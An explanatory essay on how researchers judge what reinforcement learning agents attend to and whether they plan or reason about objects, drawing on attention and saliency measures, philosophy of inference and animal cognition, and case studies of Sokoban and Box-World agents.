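# Evidence for What Reinforcement Learning Agents Attend To and Whether They Reason About Objects

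## What it means for a trained agent to attend to an object

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Today the agent is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and sums with numerical weights that training adjusts. Such agents play video games, control robots and solve box-pushing puzzles. A list of weights doesn't explain how they do it, so people borrow words from psychology and say that an agent "attends to the ball" or "reasons about the boxes". It is often unclear what would make such a statement true. "Attends to" alone has at least three technical meanings in the research literature, and the same agent can attend to an object under one meaning but not under another.

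### A small game

The game of Catch is a complete reinforcement learning problem. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of standard tests, sets it on a ten-by-five grid. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version in which a ball starts at a random square at the top and drops one square per step. The agent can move a paddle left, move it right or leave it where it is, and it earns a reward of 1.0 for catching the ball.

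An agent's observation is what it receives at each step, here a picture of the grid. Its policy maps observations to probabilities of actions. For example, with the ball two columns to the left, a good policy might put 0.96 on "left" and 0.02 on each of the other two actions. The value function is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from the present state. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor, γ, shrinks them at every step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1.0 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. If a game of Catch ends with the first ball, a ball nine steps from the paddle's row is worth about 0.91 to an agent that never misses. A ball one step away and four columns to the side is worth 0 because no agent can reach it in time.

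Training has to produce a good policy from the rewards alone. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for seven Atari video games with a method called Q-learning. The network estimates a number Q(s, a) for each action a in state s: the discounted reward to expect from taking a now and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm corrects the estimate, by a rule that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

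Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. Say the ball is one step from the paddle's row and one column to the left, the present estimate for "left" is 0.40, and α is 0.1. The agent moves left and catches the ball. The estimate rises to 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.46. Now take the state one step earlier, where the estimate for the action that leads here is 0.20. On the next visit the rule raises it to about 0.23, because the state that follows now promises 0.46. Over many games the credit for a catch works its way back up the board. (A network has no table of separate entries to overwrite, so Mnih and colleagues adjusted its weights to bring its output closer to the same target.)

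Nothing in this rule predicts where the ball will be next. Mnih and colleagues call such an algorithm model-free because it learns from samples of play and never explicitly constructs an estimate of how the game works. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a model of the environment as an optional part of a reinforcement learning system. But "model-free" describes what the engineers built in and leaves open what the network computes by the end of training. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) speculate in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their model-free agent may use its architecture much as other agents use a built-in predictive model.

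### From pixels to an action

The Atari agents of 2013 used a convolutional network, which is still the common way to process a game screen. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels, and stacked the last four frames as input to the network. Stacking matters in a game like Pong, a simple table tennis game, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

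A filter in the first layer is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over an 8 × 8 patch of the stacked frames, multiplies the weights by the pixel values, adds the products, sets a negative result to zero, moves four pixels along and repeats. Sixteen such filters give sixteen maps of 20 × 20 numbers. A second layer runs 32 filters of 4 × 4 over those maps and yields a 9 × 9 grid, in which each cell summarises a patch of 20 × 20 screen pixels in 32 numbers. The next layer has 256 units, each connected to all of these numbers, and the output layer gives one Q-estimate for each legal action. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, describes convolutional networks as shift-invariant feature recognisers, so a filter that responds to a ball in one corner also responds to it in another. However, this network does not keep a list of objects, and the label "ball" comes from the researcher.

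An attention layer lets distant parts of the image exchange information directly. Zambaldi and colleagues take the grid of cells that a convolutional network produces, add each cell's x and y coordinates to its numbers, and treat every cell as an "entity". An entity in this sense is a place, and a patch of empty floor counts as one just as a key or a ball does. From each entity the layer computes three vectors with learned weights: a query, a key and a value. It compares one entity's query with every entity's key, turns the results into shares that sum to one, and uses the shares to mix the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d standing for the length of a key, the whole operation is

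A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

This Q is unrelated to the Q in Q-learning. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper on machine translation that also explains why the scores are divided by √d. Dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards giving all the weight to one entity, at which point training hardly changes the weights.

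Suppose that in a Pong-like game, the query comes from the agent's own paddle and the keys come from the ball, the opponent's paddle and the score display. This example omits the key of the agent's paddle to keep the sum short. The query is (2, 1, 0, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Object | Key | Query · key | Divided by √d | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
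| Opponent's paddle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 4) |
| Score display | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |

The weights are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their sum, 11.11. Without the division by √d, the ball's weight would have been 0.87. The output is the weighted sum of the values, about (0.67, 1.88). The ball has two thirds of the attention and adds 0.67 to the first number and nothing to the second. The score display has a weight of only 0.09 but adds 0.90 to the second number. If the later layers respond mainly to the second number, the ball has little effect on them.

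On a 9 × 9 grid, each of the 81 entities has an attention weight for every entity, including itself, which makes 6,561 weights. A layer usually has several heads, which are sets of queries, keys and values computed in parallel, and each head has its own 6,561 weights. Reporting "the attention weight on the ball" therefore requires choosing a layer, a head and the entity whose query is used.

### Three meanings of "attends to"

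Some researchers use "attend" to refer to these attention weights. Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents on Box-World, a puzzle in which coloured keys open boxes with matching locks, and they report that in one attention head each key attends mostly to the locks it can open. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses attention weights to conclude that its agent's value network attends only to the objects that yield reward.

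Others mean that the agent's output is sensitive to a region of the image. They change the pixels there, or compute how the output would respond to a small change, and draw the result as a saliency map. This does not require an attention layer. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) uses the word this way when it describes an agent for the game Seaquest that learns to attend to an enemy on the right. The same study found that the saliency maps of untrained networks already correlate positively with human attention maps, so a map that highlights the right object does not necessarily reflect anything the agent has learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collected published statements of this sort about game-playing agents. The maps behind them came from attention weights, perturbed pixels or gradients, but the wording of the statements gives little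 indication of which method was used.

Attending to an object can also mean that the agent's behaviour depends on it, so that the agent plays differently if, for example, the ball behaves differently. This is probably what an ordinary listener understands by the phrase. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use "attention" to mean saliency summed over the pixels of each labelled object. They state that these saliency profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the features in question, so they added behavioural tests.

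A hypothetical example shows how much these meanings can differ. In this version of the Pong-like game above, the opponent's paddle stays level with the ball throughout training. The trained agent returns 95% of balls and has the attention weights shown in the table. A researcher picks a frame in which the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and blurs one region at a time, then runs whole games with one object altered.

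| Object | Attention weight | Fall in the probability of "up" when blurred | Balls returned in altered games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.67 | 0.02 | 94% (ball invisible) |
| Opponent's paddle | 0.24 | 0.15 | 21% (paddle moves at random) |
| Score display | 0.09 | 0.30 | 95% (digits scrambled) |

This agent attends to the ball if we measure attention by attention weight, and most to the score if we measure it by sensitivity. But the score never changes its play, because the agent always takes the most likely action, which remains "up" at 0.60. Its behaviour depends on the opponent's paddle, which served as a shortcut for tracking the ball throughout training. The blur understated that dependence because it left a smear at the paddle's height, which still revealed the paddle's position.

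The measures sometimes agree. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) describes an agent with a built-in attention map. Its developers also made a second map by perturbing the image point by point, and the two maps correspond well on the example frames they show. This agreement is evidence only about that agent, so other agents still need both measurements.

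### Present, used, reasoned with

A separate ambiguity concerns what the agent does with information about an object once it is in the network. The weakest claim is that the information is present inside the agent. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation. On the most permissive usage it describes, any internal state that carries information about the ball represents the ball. Even the first layer of an untrained network will usually meet this standard, because the screen image contains the ball. A stricter version requires the information to be in a convenient format, typically one from which a simple linear formula can recover the ball's position. But a convenient format does not show that the agent uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests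 on language-processing networks in which experimenters could extract a property with high accuracy although the task did not need it. Similarly, the agent in the invented game may well hold the ball's exact height in its activations, even though it plays just as well when the ball is invisible.

Saying that the agent uses the information is a causal claim. It means that the agent would act differently if the information inside the network were different. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can be relevant to the goal and easy to decode yet play no causal role in behaviour. Intervening on the network can show whether the state has a causal role, which more accurate decoding cannot do. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises one such intervention from research on language models, which is to remove the property from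 the internal representation and measure the effect on behaviour.

The strongest claim is that the agent reasons with the information. In Pong, that might mean projecting the ball's path off the wall, finding where it will arrive and choosing a move based on the result. An agent that simply moves towards the ball's current height relies fully on the ball's position but does none of this, and in many frames both agents would press the same button. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives the example of a left turn at a junction, which may follow a comparison of both paths, a stored response to a familiar scene or a local rule. Sion writes about language models, but reinforcement learning agents also require separate evidence that they have information about possible futures, that they compute with it, and that this computation influences their choice. What should count as reasoning is a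 further dispute, with a history in philosophy and the study of animals.

To reason about the ball, an agent must have information about it and use that information. But an agent can have the information without using it, or use it without reasoning. A large attention weight shows that a layer takes in information from the ball's position, but later layers may not use it. Sensitivity tests show that the ball affects the output, but only for the frames and perturbations tested. Even if the agent's behaviour depends completely on the ball, that doesn't show how the agent gets from the ball to the action.

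These differences matter when an agent is used in new conditions, because it may fail if a cue it uses changes but can lose a cue it only encodes without harm. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Agents trained with three of their algorithms (QR-DQN, A2C and PPO) reached similar scores of about 400. The QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their measured saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the QR-DQN agents lost, in the worst case, nearly all of their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents performed much as before.

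## What would count as reasoning about objects

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid.

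Two agents might make identical moves to push a box the long way round a wall. One has compared the two routes and found that pushing the box along the short one would block a corridor. The other goes the long way because that earned reward in thousands of similar layouts during training. Whether the second agent reasons about the box depends on the standard we apply, and psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed quite different ones.

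### Success on new arrangements

Animal psychologists have faced this problem for more than a century. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a terrier that opened a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog poke its head through the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch, and then get quicker over the following weeks. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought the dog understood latches. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan stated the rule known as Morgan's canon, which says that psychologists should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it.

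To apply the canon in an experiment, a researcher has to name the lower explanation and find a case where it predicts something different. In the two-cup task, a researcher hides food in one of two cups and shows the animal that one is empty. An animal that reaches for the other cup may have reasoned by elimination, or it may simply avoid cups it has seen empty. *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) separated these explanations by using four cups in two pairs, with a sticker hidden in each pair. Once a child has seen that one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has a one-half chance of holding one. A child who avoids the empty cup and chooses at random among the other three picks the certain cup a third of the time. Children aged three and older picked it more often than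 that, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not.

The same approach is harder to apply to a trained agent because the agent has had so much practice. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, enough to learn rules far more complex than "avoid the empty cup". For example, the rule "never push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target" works on countless layouts the agent has never seen. A new layout is therefore informative only if a specific simpler rule fails on it. Suppose the simpler rule is "push a box onto a target whenever the two are adjacent", and the target is at the mouth of a corridor that the agent still has to enter. An agent following this rule blocks the corridor, while an agent that looks ahead moves the box aside first. Success on this layout rules out that simple rule, but a more elaborate rule might still explain it.

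Psychologists and philosophers dispute whether the canon deserves its authority. The primatologist Frans de Waal uses the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that may have them. Fitzpatrick (2008), in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon*, argues that researchers should follow the evidence and suspend judgement when it is inconclusive, instead of defaulting to the lower faculty. The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a related complaint about AI in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warning against measuring machines by an idealised picture of human thought.

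The canon is also hard to apply to neural networks because there is no agreed scale for ranking their processes as higher or lower. A store of a million remembered situations may be a more complicated mechanism than a search three moves deep. Morgan added in a later edition that his rule doesn't forbid the higher explanation when there is independent evidence for it, and researchers can look for such evidence inside a network. The canon is a poor reason to assume that the rival explanation is true, and is probably most useful as a requirement to name that explanation and test it.

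### Whether behaviour can ever be enough

Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no series of behavioural tests, however long, could settle whether a system is intelligent. He imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence A, their machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types the next sentence, and so on. It will respond sensibly to anything, yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The process need not resemble ours,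 and Block would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently.

Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is his reply to the objection that nobody could build it. He puts the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe.

A lookup table is much more plausible in a puzzle game. On one 8 × 8 layout, four identical boxes can occupy at most 635,376 sets of squares, and the agent can stand on any of the remaining 60, which makes about 38 million positions. A table with the right move for each position would fit on a phone, so perfect play on a single layout is weak evidence of reasoning. With many layouts, a table soon becomes impossible, because if each of the 64 squares may or may not be a wall, there are 2⁶⁴ wall patterns, or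 about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An agent that solves a large random sample of unfamiliar layouts can't be using a plain table, though it may be using a compact set of rules.

Block's argument implies that we should look inside the agent, but he says little about what to look for. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, and admits he cannot say much more.

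Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends nearly the opposite view, though he doesn't discuss Block's machine. In what he calls the intentional strategy, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. Block's machine would seem to qualify by this standard.

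The standard is stricter than it sounds. Dennett considers a lectern that "believes" it stands at the centre of the civilised world and "wants" to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could already predict that without giving it beliefs and desires. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for them, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little ties its states to heat in particular. As a system gains more senses and ways to act, fewer interpretations fit it, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about this room and its temperature.

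Suppose a researcher predicts 1,000 of a Sokoban agent's moves in two ways. The first assumes that the agent knows where the boxes are and wants them on the targets. The second uses the rule "push the nearest box towards the nearest target". The first gets 930 moves right and the second 910. These totals are close because the two predictions are the same for 900 of the moves, so only the other 100 help decide between them. On those, the first is right 60 times and the second 40, which gives moderate support for attributing a goal to the agent.

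Dennett separates this pattern in behaviour from the question of what produces it. He thinks a brain must contain some compact scheme of representation, because the number of situations it has to handle would otherwise overwhelm it, but he regards this as a separate hypothesis that might be false. His standard therefore suits claims such as "the agent wants the box on the target", whereas saying that an agent reasons is a claim about a process. The two agents at the start of this section are equally predictable from their beliefs and goals, although only one compared the routes. To tell them apart, we need to follow Block and look at the processes inside them.

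### Drawing a conclusion from premises

Philosophers who study inference usually start with a person who moves from one belief to another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of waking up, remembering that it rained last night, knowing that rain makes the streets wet, and concluding that the streets are wet. The earlier beliefs cause the later one, but causation isn't enough for inference. Thinking "I am having so much fun" might directly and routinely cause a habitually depressed man to think that there is so much suffering in the world, but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian says that a thinker infers only if he takes his premises to support his conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He calls this the Taking Condition.

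A network can have states like the depressed man's thoughts. Activations that encode a box to the agent's right may raise the probability of "right" every time, just because training strengthened that connection. If a researcher edits those activations and the action changes, this shows that the activations affect the action, but not that the agent worked out whether pushing the box would help.

The Taking Condition is hard to spell out even for people. If "taking" means believing that the premises support the conclusion, then a child who works out where a playmate is hiding needs the concept of support, which seems too sophisticated for a child. If the thinker has to use that belief as an extra premise, he needs another belief to connect it to the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian also considers the idea that to infer is to follow a rule, but applying a rule to a case seems to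 require another inference.

Several philosophers have therefore weakened the taking condition or given it up. Wright (2012), in a reply to Boghossian, argues for dropping it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, suggests that the extra element is a feeling that the conclusion follows. In a later paper, Boghossian himself sorts inferences into grades and says that the rain example seems to involve no taking state. *Inferential transitions* gives the account that would be easiest to apply to a network. It holds that inference is, at its core, a matter of transitions between representations, guided by rules built into the system's architecture. But these representations have to be "discursive", roughly meaning structured like sentences,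 and it is far from obvious that the activations of a game-playing network are.

Boghossian discusses only conscious, voluntary reasoning by a person, and he explicitly leaves out practical reasoning, the kind that ends in an action. An agent that chooses where to push a box is doing something closer to practical reasoning, if it is reasoning at all. So the agent might plan even if it does nothing like "taking", and proof that it plans wouldn't show that it infers in Boghossian's sense.

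Buckner's *Rational Inference* (2019), which concerns animals and infants without language, sets a less demanding standard. He argues that practical inferences are fundamentally judgements about categories, in which the animal sees the present situation as similar to a kind of situation where a certain action makes sense. He counts such a judgement as rational if it is sensitive to the internal structure of the animal's reasons for acting and if the features it matches fit the way the animal's environment works. He also looks for evidence that animals are sensitive to these similarity assessments in a way that gives them some control over their judgements.

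On this account, the second of our two Sokoban agents might be making rational inferences, depending on which similarities between layouts it responds to. The arrangement of boxes, walls and targets affects how the puzzle can be solved, but colour doesn't. Buckner's account conflicts with a common use of Morgan's canon. Experimenters who find that an animal responds to similarity often conclude that it wasn't reasoning, but Buckner would count some of these responses as a basic form of reasoning. More data won't resolve this disagreement, so anyone who says that an agent "reasons" should state which standard they mean.

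### Planning without a built-in model

Planning is a narrower notion and easier to test. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually defined it as using an explicit model of the world to find the actions with the best predicted long-term results. The game-playing program MuZero does this by searching through possible futures with a model it has learned. Under this definition a model-free agent couldn't plan, whatever its network had learned to compute, so there would be nothing to investigate.

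Bush and colleagues therefore drop the demand for an explicit model and ask only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions somehow. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans, in their sense, if it

- forms plans,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- acts under the influence of these plans.

They point out that classical AI and neuroscience use similar definitions. Their own definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes agents that use a model only during training to improve their policy.

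The definition excludes several cases that could be mistaken for planning. A Q-learning agent's estimates alone do not amount to planning. They could be called predictions of consequences, but the agent need not form any sequence of later actions to produce them. An agent that has memorised a route through a familiar level follows a sequence of actions but never evaluates it. A network might also compute a good plan in a layer that has no effect on its moves, in which case the plan doesn't explain its behaviour. Block's lookup table doesn't qualify either, because its programmers did the evaluating before the game began.

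Evaluation is the hardest of the conditions to establish. In their Sokoban experiments, Bush and colleagues used probes and interventions to measure the formation and influence of plans, but their evidence for evaluation was examples in which the agent appears to drop a bad route for a better one. These examples are suggestive, but the network could merely be correcting its first guess by a learned rule, without predicting where the first route would have led.

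Bush and colleagues also used their method to reject a hypothesis, that the agent stores a simple list of its next moves, up to ten steps ahead. Probes trained to read this list from the network did only slightly better than probes trained on the picture of the board. Rejecting the hypothesis on this evidence assumes that the agent would store such a list in a form that a linear probe can read.

### Representing a box as an object

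An agent could meet all of these conditions without treating boxes as objects. Bush and colleagues looked for plans made of facts about squares, such as the direction in which the next box will leave a given square. Finding such plans doesn't show whether the agent keeps track of which box is which. To claim that an agent reasons about objects, we need evidence that it represents them.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for representation in language models that carry over easily to game-playing agents. For part of a network to represent the column a box is in, that part must carry information about the column, the rest of the network must use that information for the task, and that part must be able to misrepresent the column.

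The condition about misrepresentation separates a representation from a mere effect. The pixels on the screen carry information about the box, but we wouldn't say that they can be wrong about it. Suppose the box is in column 5 and a researcher changes the activations to the pattern that normally goes with column 3. If the agent then walks to the place from which it could push a box in column 3, it is acting on a false representation, and its mistake is the one we would predict. If it wanders aimlessly, the edit may just have damaged the network. A specific, predictable error is therefore much better evidence of a representation than a general fall in the score.

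"The box is in column 3" could be a fact about a brown patch. I am inclined to require more than position as evidence that an agent treats the patch as an object. The requirements below concern different abilities, which an agent could have separately.

One sign of reasoning about objects is telling them apart, such as keeping track of which box the agent was moving after two identical boxes pass close to each other. Games like Sokoban don't require this because any box may go on any target. To test for it, a researcher would have to add a task in which each box has its own target.

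Objects persist when something hides them. An agent that receives only the last four frames, as the Atari agents of 2013 did, can't keep track of a ball that has been out of sight for longer than that, however well it plays, unless something else on the screen reveals the ball's position. In Sokoban the whole board is always visible, so success there is no evidence that an agent can keep track of hidden objects.

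An agent that reasons about objects should use the relations between them. Whether a box can move depends on what is next to it. To push a box to the right, the agent needs a free square on the box's left to stand on and another on its right for the box to enter. The box looks the same whether or not those squares are free, so an agent that responds only to the box's appearance and position will sometimes try pushes that can't work.

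One sign that an agent reasons about objects is that it responds correctly when a single relation between them changes. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, with a clear path between them. If a wall is added on one of the squares between them and nothing else changes, the best route changes, perhaps to a detour through the row above. A good test uses many such pairs of boards, along with pairs in which the added wall is somewhere irrelevant. The agent should switch to the new best route in the first kind of pair and keep its original route in the second.

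### Matching the claim to the evidence

These demands call for different kinds of evidence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about research on language models, sorts the evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The ladder's three levels are questions of association (does A go together with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (would changing A have changed B in this particular case?). Evidence for an answer at one level doesn't by itself justify an answer at the next.

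Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict when the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not produce the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has an effect under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the researchers have found the one mechanism responsible, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of request. A statement about what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt applies only to that prompt, unless a further argument supports generalising it.

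Three kinds of claim about a Sokoban agent are easy to confuse. "We can read the box's position from layer 2" is associational. "Changing the encoded position changes where the agent goes" is interventional. "The agent took the long way round on move 12 because it represented the short way as blocked" is counterfactual, since it implies that the agent would otherwise have gone the short way. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without controlled supervision. Such claims are easier to test in games, because a researcher can often restore the exact position at move 12, fix any random choices, change the activations and watch what happens. But the result supports the claim only if the edit changed what the agent represents about the short route and nothing else, which is difficult to guarantee.

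Even the right kind of question may not have a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether two properties vary independently in a model requires cases in which one changes and the other stays the same. In the invented Pong-like game, where the opponent's paddle stays level with the ball, a probe trained to find the ball's height might be reading the paddle's height instead. More frames of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, but a few with the ball and paddle at different heights could.

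The table gives the least evidence that would support each claim, along with the rival explanation that most needs excluding.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Rival explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has information about the box's position | A probe reads the position from the activations better than the same kind of probe reads it from the raw input (association) | The probe works out the position itself, or reads something that always accompanies it |
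| The agent uses a representation of the position | Changing the encoded position produces the specific error that a false position would cause (intervention) | The edit damages the network in general |
| The agent treats the box as a lasting, distinct object | It keeps track of the right box among identical ones and after the box goes out of sight | It responds to appearance or to a fixed place |
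| The agent uses relations between objects | It changes its route correctly when one relevant wall moves, and keeps it when an irrelevant wall moves | It has learned typical layouts or a local rule |
| The agent plans | Its activations contain possible action sequences, it rejects those with bad predicted results, and changing a sequence changes its route | It recalls a stored route or corrects its moves by a learned rule |
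| The agent took this route because the other was blocked | With the same position restored, removing only the represented obstacle makes it take the other route (counterfactual) | The edit changed something else that affects the choice |

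## What a higher score shows and what it leaves open

When an agent plays well, researchers often infer that it reasons. Zambaldi and colleagues designed Box-World, a puzzle with coloured keys and locks, to require reasoning about relations between objects. An agent with attention layers scored far higher on it than one without them. That result rules out some simple explanations of the agent's play, but several quite different mechanisms could still have produced it.

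### Keys, locks and dead ends

Box-World is a room of 12 × 12 squares seen from above. A single coloured pixel is a loose key, which the agent picks up by walking over it. A box is two adjacent coloured pixels. The right pixel is the lock, which opens only with a key of the same colour, and the left pixel is the box's content, usually another key. One box contains a gem, shown as a white pixel. The agent can use each key only once, and a pixel in the top-left corner shows which key it is carrying.

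In each level, one sequence of boxes leads to the gem, and up to four distractor branches of boxes lead to dead ends. The agent earns 10 points for the gem and 1 for each box on the right path. It loses 1 point for opening a distractor box, which also ends the level.

Suppose the agent holds a red key and two boxes have red locks. One contains a blue key and the other a green key. The gem is in a box with a blue lock, and nothing in the room has a green lock. The agent has to choose the box containing the blue key, and it can't tell this from the locks alone. Zambaldi and colleagues call this arrangement forward branching. They also trained agents on levels with backward branching, in which each key opens only one box, though several boxes may contain keys of the same colour. A reactive rule of taking the current key to the matching lock is enough there.

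That rule often fails on forward-branching levels. An agent that picks at random between two matching locks is right half the time, so it reaches the gem in one out of 16 levels with four such forks. If levels with zero, one, two, three or four distractor branches are equally common, the rule solves about 39% of levels when every branch starts from a different key, and about 46% when all branches start from the same key.

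### The two agents and their scores

Both agents begin with two small convolutional layers. The relational agent passes the resulting grid of cells through one or more attention blocks, which all use the same weights. It then keeps only the largest value of each feature across the grid (max-pooling), and four fully connected layers turn the result into a policy and a value estimate. The control agent is the same except that three to six blocks of ordinary convolutional layers replace the attention blocks.

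| Test | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the kind used in training (1 to 4 boxes to the gem) | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes to the gem | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes to the gem | over 88% | 0% |
| 10 boxes to the gem | over 88% | 0% |
| Key-lock pairs never needed to reach the gem in training | 97% | 13% |

Luck can't explain these scores, since random moves solve 2.3% of one-box levels and almost no four-box levels. The reactive rule can't explain the 98% score either. To choose correctly at so many forks, the relational agent must respond to both what the boxes contain and where those contents lead.

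It is less clear how far ahead the agent looks. In the easier version of the task, distractor branches were one box long, so the wrong box contained a key that opened nothing. An agent could avoid that box by checking whether the key inside matched any lock in the room. In the harder version, the branches were three boxes long, so the agent had to follow a chain of boxes to make the same check. Zambaldi and colleagues found that one attention block was enough for the short branches but that the long ones required more, as we would expect if each block performs roughly one step of the check.

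This makes the result on ten-box levels less impressive than it looks. An agent that avoids any box leading to a dead end within three steps will reach the gem without having to work out the whole route, however long the path is, provided the distractor branches are no longer than in training. To test for longer plans, an experimenter would have to lengthen the distractor branches as well as the path to the gem.

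### Why the control agent might have done worse

Some of the relational agent's advantage may come from its long-range connections rather than its ability to relate objects. A 3 × 3 convolutional layer moves information by one cell in each direction. The control agent has two such layers per block, so information travels about six cells through three blocks and about twelve through six. The colour of the carried key is in the top-left corner, and a lock may be on the far side of the room. An attention block combines the two in one step, whereas the smaller control networks can't do so until after max-pooling.

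Attention also uses the same weights for every pair of cells. Once the layer has learned to link a red key to a red lock, it can link them wherever they are. A convolutional filter applies everywhere too, but it compares cells at fixed distances from each other, so a lock two squares to the right of a key and a lock five squares below it are different patterns. The relational agent also reuses its weights from one block to the next, which may help it repeat a check along a chain.

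Network size is unlikely to explain the higher score. By a rough count from the layer sizes in the appendix, the control agent's blocks have about 12,000 weights each, or 73,000 for six, while the attention block has fewer than 30,000.

Further control agents could help distinguish these explanations. One could limit attention to nearby cells, which keeps the pairwise comparison but removes the long range. Another could be a convolutional network with an added layer that gives every cell the average of all the others, which provides long range without pairwise comparison. A third could use separate weights in each attention block. If the agent with short-range attention also fell to 5% on six-box levels, we would attribute much of the original result to range.

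### Matching colours and understanding locks

Zambaldi and colleagues argue that an attention layer that has learned a general notion of unlocking should work for combinations of key and lock that the agent has never observed. The 97% on held-out pairs fits this prediction, but those pairs had appeared in training on distractor paths, where the agent could see them without ever needing them to reach the gem. Memorising the pairs that had earned reward would not have been enough to pass this test. However, a key has the same colour as its lock, so the rule "go to the lock that looks like this key" works for every pair without any notion of unlocking.

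The researchers recognised this problem in their pictures of the attention weights. In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, each key attended mostly to the agent, which may help the agent find its way. The first pattern could simply reflect matching colours, so they repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours, leaving no key resembling its lock. Keys and their locks still attended to each other, all objects attended to the agent's location, and the agent and the gem attended to each other.

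This repeat is good evidence that the attention pattern doesn't depend on similar appearance, which could explain the results with colours. But the network could have memorised the coded pairings one by one, since there are only 20 kinds of key and 20 kinds of lock. Zambaldi and colleagues report the attention weights from the repeat but not the scores on held-out pairs, where memorisation would be most likely to fail.

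An experiment for children suggests a better test. In the Box Task, which *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) describes, the right key matches the number of shapes on a box, and keys of the same colour as the box never open it. The children then see pictures of new boxes, each with four keys to choose from. One key matches the colour, one the shape, one the number, and one has a wrong number. The children can't find the right key by matching colours or remembering particular boxes.

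Box-World could have a similar rule. For example, each key might open the lock whose colour comes next in the rainbow, with a lock of the key's own colour nearby as a decoy. If the agent chose the right lock for key-lock pairs left out of training, it would have learned a rule that goes beyond matching identical colours or memorising a list of pairs.

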